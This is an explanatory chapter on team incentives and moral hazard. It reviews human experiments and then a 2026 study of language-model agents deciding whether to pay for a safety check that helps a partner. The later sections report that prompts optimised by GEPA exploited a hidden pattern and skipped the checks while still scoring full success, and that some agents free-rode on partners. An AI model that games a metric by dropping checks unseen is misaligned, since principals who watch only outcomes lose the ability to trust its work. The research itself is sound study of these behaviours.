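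Field studies capture things that laboratories leave out, such as colleagues watching and helping each other. Nalbantian and Schotter found that earlier studies of group pay in firms overwhelmingly reported positive effects, but that many had not ruled out other causes. Hamilton, Nickerson and Owan (2003) later studied a garment plant that moved from individual to group piece rates, and found that teams raised productivity by 14 per cent on average. The most productive workers tended to join teams first, often at a loss in pay, which suggests that they valued teamwork for itself. Workers joined at different times and partly by choice, so this was not a clean experiment. Friebel and co-authors (2017) ran one by offering a team bonus to randomly selected shops in a chain of 193. Sales rose by 3 per cent, and each dollar of bonus brought in 2.10 dollars of profit.

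Both studies show that team pay can raise output. Neither could measure the workers' cost of effort, so the results don't show whether output rose by as much as the theory predicts from the workers' shares.

### Unequal pay for equal work

Winter's theorem implies that a principal who wants to rule out joint shirking by identical agents should pay them unequally if their efforts are complements. Goerg, Kube and Zultan (2009) tested this in *Treating Equals Unequally*, using groups of three at the University of Bonn. Working cost a participant 90 in experimental currency. With complements, the group made 20, 40, 65 or 100 units when nobody, one, two or all three worked. With substitutes, it made 20, 55, 80 or 100.

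With complements, a participant who works alone adds 20 units, so he needs 90/20 = 4.5 per unit. If one other works, he adds 25 units and needs 3.6, and if both others work, he adds 35 and needs about 2.6. Winter's ranking argument therefore implies that rates of 5, 4 and 3 get everyone to work. Equal rates of 4 cost the same in total but also allow an equilibrium in which everyone shirks. With substitutes, the required rate rises as more of the others work, so the participant on 3 should shirk.

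| Pay per unit | Efforts are | Predicted to work | Actually worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4 and 3 | complements | all | 91.7% |
| 4, 4 and 4 | complements | all or nobody | 72.2% |
| 5, 4 and 3 | substitutes | all except the one on 3 | 65.3% |

The last row is very close to the prediction of two workers in three, and the participant on 3 worked only 22 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent when efforts were complements. The evidence that unequal pay beats equal pay is weaker. The gap of almost 20 points is large, but the comparison had only 23 groups, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in fifteen (*p* = 0.065).

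Participants' guesses about each other support Winter's explanation that the high rate reassures the others. With unequal rates, 83 per cent expected both partners to work, compared with 62 per cent with equal rates.

Concerns about fairness could have undone this. If the participant on 5 works while the other two shirk, he ends up with 5 × 40 − 90 = 110, and they get 160 and 120. If nobody works, he gets 100. He therefore gains only 10 by working, and even a mild dislike of being behind would outweigh that. Goerg and colleagues calculate that everyone shirking would again be an equilibrium if each unit by which someone else is ahead bothered him as much as losing a sixth of a unit himself. They expected such feelings to matter but found only slight evidence of them.

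No participant in that experiment chose the rates. Fischer and Steiger (2009), in *Exploring the Effects of Unequal and Secretive Pay*, added a participant who acted as principal and offered each of two agents a bonus of either 21 or 42. In half of the sessions, a lottery set the bonuses instead. The project was worth 100 to the principal, and working cost each agent 9. The project succeeded for certain if both agents worked, half the time if one did and a quarter of the time if neither did, and everyone received the expected value of the result. An agent offered 42 should always work, and one offered 21 should work if he is at least 71 per cent sure that his partner will.

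When agents could see each other's bonuses, those on 21 worked at the following rates:

| Who set the bonuses | Partner also on 21 | Partner on 42 |
|---|---|---|
| A participant | 25% | 54% |
| A lottery | 72% | 62% |

With a human principal, agents on 21 worked more than twice as often when they saw a partner on 42, and the difference grew as they gained experience. If resentment of unequal pay were the main force, they would have worked less. Agents punished a low bonus that another person had chosen for them, but shirked much less when the low bonus came from a lottery.

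Unequal pay was also better for the principal. At these rates, if agents offered 42 almost always work, an unequal pair of bonuses leaves the principal about 28 on average, while two bonuses of 21 leave about 23. When agents could see the bonuses, principals learned this and offered unequal ones more often in later rounds, although Fischer and Steiger had expected them to avoid open discrimination. The 54 per cent work rate is still far below the 100 per cent that the theory predicts for an agent whose partner is nearly certain to work.

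Fischer and Steiger also ran sessions in which agents knew only their own bonus. When a participant set the pay, agents with a bonus of 21 worked 29 per cent of the time. The formula of Halac and colleagues gives a smallest secret bonus of 2 × 9/0.75 = 24 for these two agents, so 21 was too little to make shirking unattractive, and the result does not count against their analysis of secret offers.

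### AI agents at the threshold

Language models now also work in teams, where one agent may have to spend time and computing power on a check that benefits another. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, turned this into a text game. Each agent has a case with several options, each with a visible value. One option is secretly unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which, by making a query at cost *k*. An agent that queries can then post a warning, but it gives up the chance to answer an easy question of its own, worth 0.35. At the end, each agent picks an option, and the team succeeds if every agent has picked the best safe one.

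In the first test, Malenfant scripted the partner so that the team always succeeded if there was a query and always failed otherwise. The total team reward is 1, and the tested agent receives a share *α* of it. The agent's 0.15 reward for its own final choice is the same with or without a query, so it does not affect the incentive to query.

- If the agent queries, it gets *α − k*.
- If it answers its own question, it gets 0.35.

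It should therefore query when *α* is at least 0.35 + *k*. With *k* = 0.1, the agent needs a share of 0.45. This is the formula for the smallest share again, where the cost of effort is the query cost plus the 0.35 forgone and the marginal contribution is the whole reward of 1.

Malenfant presented 67 combinations of *α* and *k* to each of five models, 45 times each, and looked for the share at which a model began to query more than half the time. Three models switched close to the predicted share, with an average error of 0.013 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.024 for Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Sol never queried when the share was 0.05 below the predicted one and always queried when it was 0.05 above.

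Human participants were never this exact, but the models had the payoffs in the prompt and only had to compare two numbers. In its written reasons, Sol compared 0.50 for its own question with 0.45 for the query. The test therefore shows that a model can apply the formula when given the figures. In actual work, an agent would first have to estimate its own marginal contribution.

The other two models, Muse Spark 1.1 and Anthropic's Fable 5, queried more than half the time at every share, including zero, so they had no threshold to measure. When the share was too small to justify a query, Fable 5 still queried in 97.9 per cent of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46.3 per cent. Both answered every question about the payoffs correctly, so neither had misread them. In one case Fable 5 wrote that it would not give up the safety of the other agent's case for "a tiny private gain".

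Opus queried 15 per cent of the time when its share was 0.05 too small, but about 59 per cent of the time when its share was smaller still. No model of shares predicts this increase. Opus followed the payoffs when the decision was close, but often ignored them when they clearly favoured letting the other agent fail.

A principal might welcome such an agent, because it works for less than the formula requires. Malenfant's design may have encouraged the behaviour, though. Malenfant prompted the models for a line of reasoning that included a payoff check and a safety or format check, and the game used the word "unsafe". The rewards were also only numbers in a text, which a model gives up more easily than a student gives up cash. Newer versions of these models have since come out and may behave differently.

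### When the partner is not scripted

In the full game, no script guarantees that a query will help. With *k* = 0.1 and equal shares, each agent gets 0.55 if both query and 0.35 if neither does. If only one queries, it gets −0.10 and the other gets 0.50. There are two equilibria, one in which both query and one in which neither does, as with the piano movers. An agent should query only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that its partner will.

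The table compares the two tests. The second column shows how often each model queried in the scripted test even though its share was too small.

| Model | Queried when it did not pay (scripted partner) | Queried in the full game | Team success in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 90% | 78% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 70% | 51% | 22% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 44% | 20% |
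| Fable 5 | 98% | 27% | 0% |

Fable, the most selfless model in the scripted test, was the least cooperative in the full game, where it mostly kept its local reward. Sol, which had followed its private payoff exactly in the scripted test, cooperated every time in the full game. A likely reason for Fable's change is that the scripted prompt specified exactly what harm it would do by not querying, while in the full game the harm was uncertain and a query helped only if the rest of the chain worked. Fable and Muse also gave answers in an invalid format about half the time, so some of their failures were unrelated to incentives. Smaller models did worse. Of the 14 models with downloadable weights, 11 brought the team to success about 1 per cent of the time or less, compared with about 12 per cent for random valid moves.

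Malenfant then raised the query cost. Above 0.15, it is no longer an equilibrium for both agents to query, because each would gain by answering its own question instead. Up to 0.30, however, both are still better off if both query than if neither does. Sol queried 78 per cent of the time at a cost of 0.20, 70 per cent at 0.30 and only 4 per cent at 0.40, roughly as if it were maximising the team's total reward. The students in groups of six also gave more than their private interest justified, but the excess shrank over 25 rounds. Malenfant's models played separate episodes, so they could not adjust to how their partners had played before.

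Querying is riskier in larger groups, because the team succeeds only if every member queries. In a group of ten, an agent should query only if it is nearly 99 per cent sure that each of the other nine will. Opus's query rate fell from 90 per cent in groups of two to 15 per cent in groups of ten, and its teams of six or more never succeeded. Sol queried 96 per cent of the time in groups of ten, and its teams of that size succeeded 69 per cent of the time, about what we would expect if each agent queried independently at that rate.

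### Full success with almost no effort

Malenfant also tried to improve the models by rewriting their instructions with GEPA, a method in which a model reads its own scored attempts and proposes better prompts. With Muse, this raised team success from 22.2 to 100 per cent and cut the query rate from 51.1 to 0.3 per cent.

In Malenfant's standard version of the game, the unsafe option was always the one with the highest visible value. Nobody told the models this, but they could infer it from the scores. All three prompts that GEPA produced for Muse told the agent to assume that the most valuable option is unsafe and take the next most valuable one. An agent that follows this rule can avoid the unsafe option without a warning from anyone.

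To confirm this, Malenfant kept the prompts fixed and changed the pattern. When the unsafe option no longer depended on value, team success fell to 12.5 per cent. When the least valuable option was the unsafe one, it fell to zero. Without the new prompts, Muse succeeded 89 per cent of the time in the first version and 100 per cent in the second. With one of Opus's three optimised prompts, the agents queried every time and succeeded in all three versions. The other two prompts relied on the pattern and failed as Muse's did.

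Skipping the query was rational as long as the pattern held. Once an agent can guess the unsafe option, its partner's query adds nothing to the chance of success, so no share would make the query worthwhile. The formula still holds, but learning has changed one of its inputs, the query's effect on the chance of success. A principal who computed shares from the original game would now be paying for information that nobody needs. If the principal saw only the team's success, it would notice that the agents had stopped checking only after the pattern changed.

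Malenfant's answer is a training method called CREDIT, which builds sets of cases that look identical but hide different unsafe options, so no rule based on visible values can solve them all. It rewards a query only if the team does better with it than without it in every case in the set. With Muse's new prompts, the agents queried and succeeded every time in all three versions of the game. But they also kept paying for useless queries. When the least valuable option was unsafe, Opus still queried every time, although its queries never improved the result.

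### Contracts that machines choose or design

In Malenfant's game the contract is fixed, but other researchers have let models choose it. Malenfant describes an experiment by Kirshner, Pan and Wu (2025) in which language models played both principal and agent. The principals could choose an enforceable incentive contract, one that relied on trust, or one with a bonus, and the agents then chose how much costly effort to exert. The principals preferred the enforceable contract, and more deliberation brought behaviour closer to the equilibrium. Each game had one principal and one agent, so it did not involve free riding within a team.

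Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026), in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, trained a neural network to design incentives. Their method is meant to work for many problems, and they tested it on three, including contracts for several agents. The first network takes a description of the problem and sets the players' payoffs. A second network, trained beforehand, predicts which equilibrium the players will reach. The training procedure then works backwards through both networks to calculate how small changes to the first would have improved the result, and adjusts it accordingly. A single trained network can handle games with 2 to 16 actions per player.

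Working backwards requires the predicted equilibrium to change smoothly as the payoffs change. Nash equilibria can appear and vanish suddenly, so Thoma and colleagues use correlated or coarse correlated equilibria, which learning agents tend towards, and allow each player a tiny gain from deviating. They then pick the equilibrium with the highest entropy, which spreads its probability most evenly over the players' possible choices.

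This avoids assuming that agents play the equilibrium that suits the principal best, but it relies on another assumption, which can matter a lot, as the piano movers example shows. In the most evenly spread correlated equilibrium with shares of 0.21, both men work 53 per cent of the time and both shirk 36 per cent of the time. If the firm raises both shares to 0.3, both men work only 26 per cent of the time in the most evenly spread equilibrium. This happens because higher shares make it easier to sustain plans in which just one man works, and the rule favours spreading probability evenly across outcomes. A network that used this prediction would therefore not raise the shares from 0.21 to 0.3. The behaviour of the students in Bonn and Jena gives little reason to believe the prediction, since they worked more often when they had better reason to expect their partners to work.
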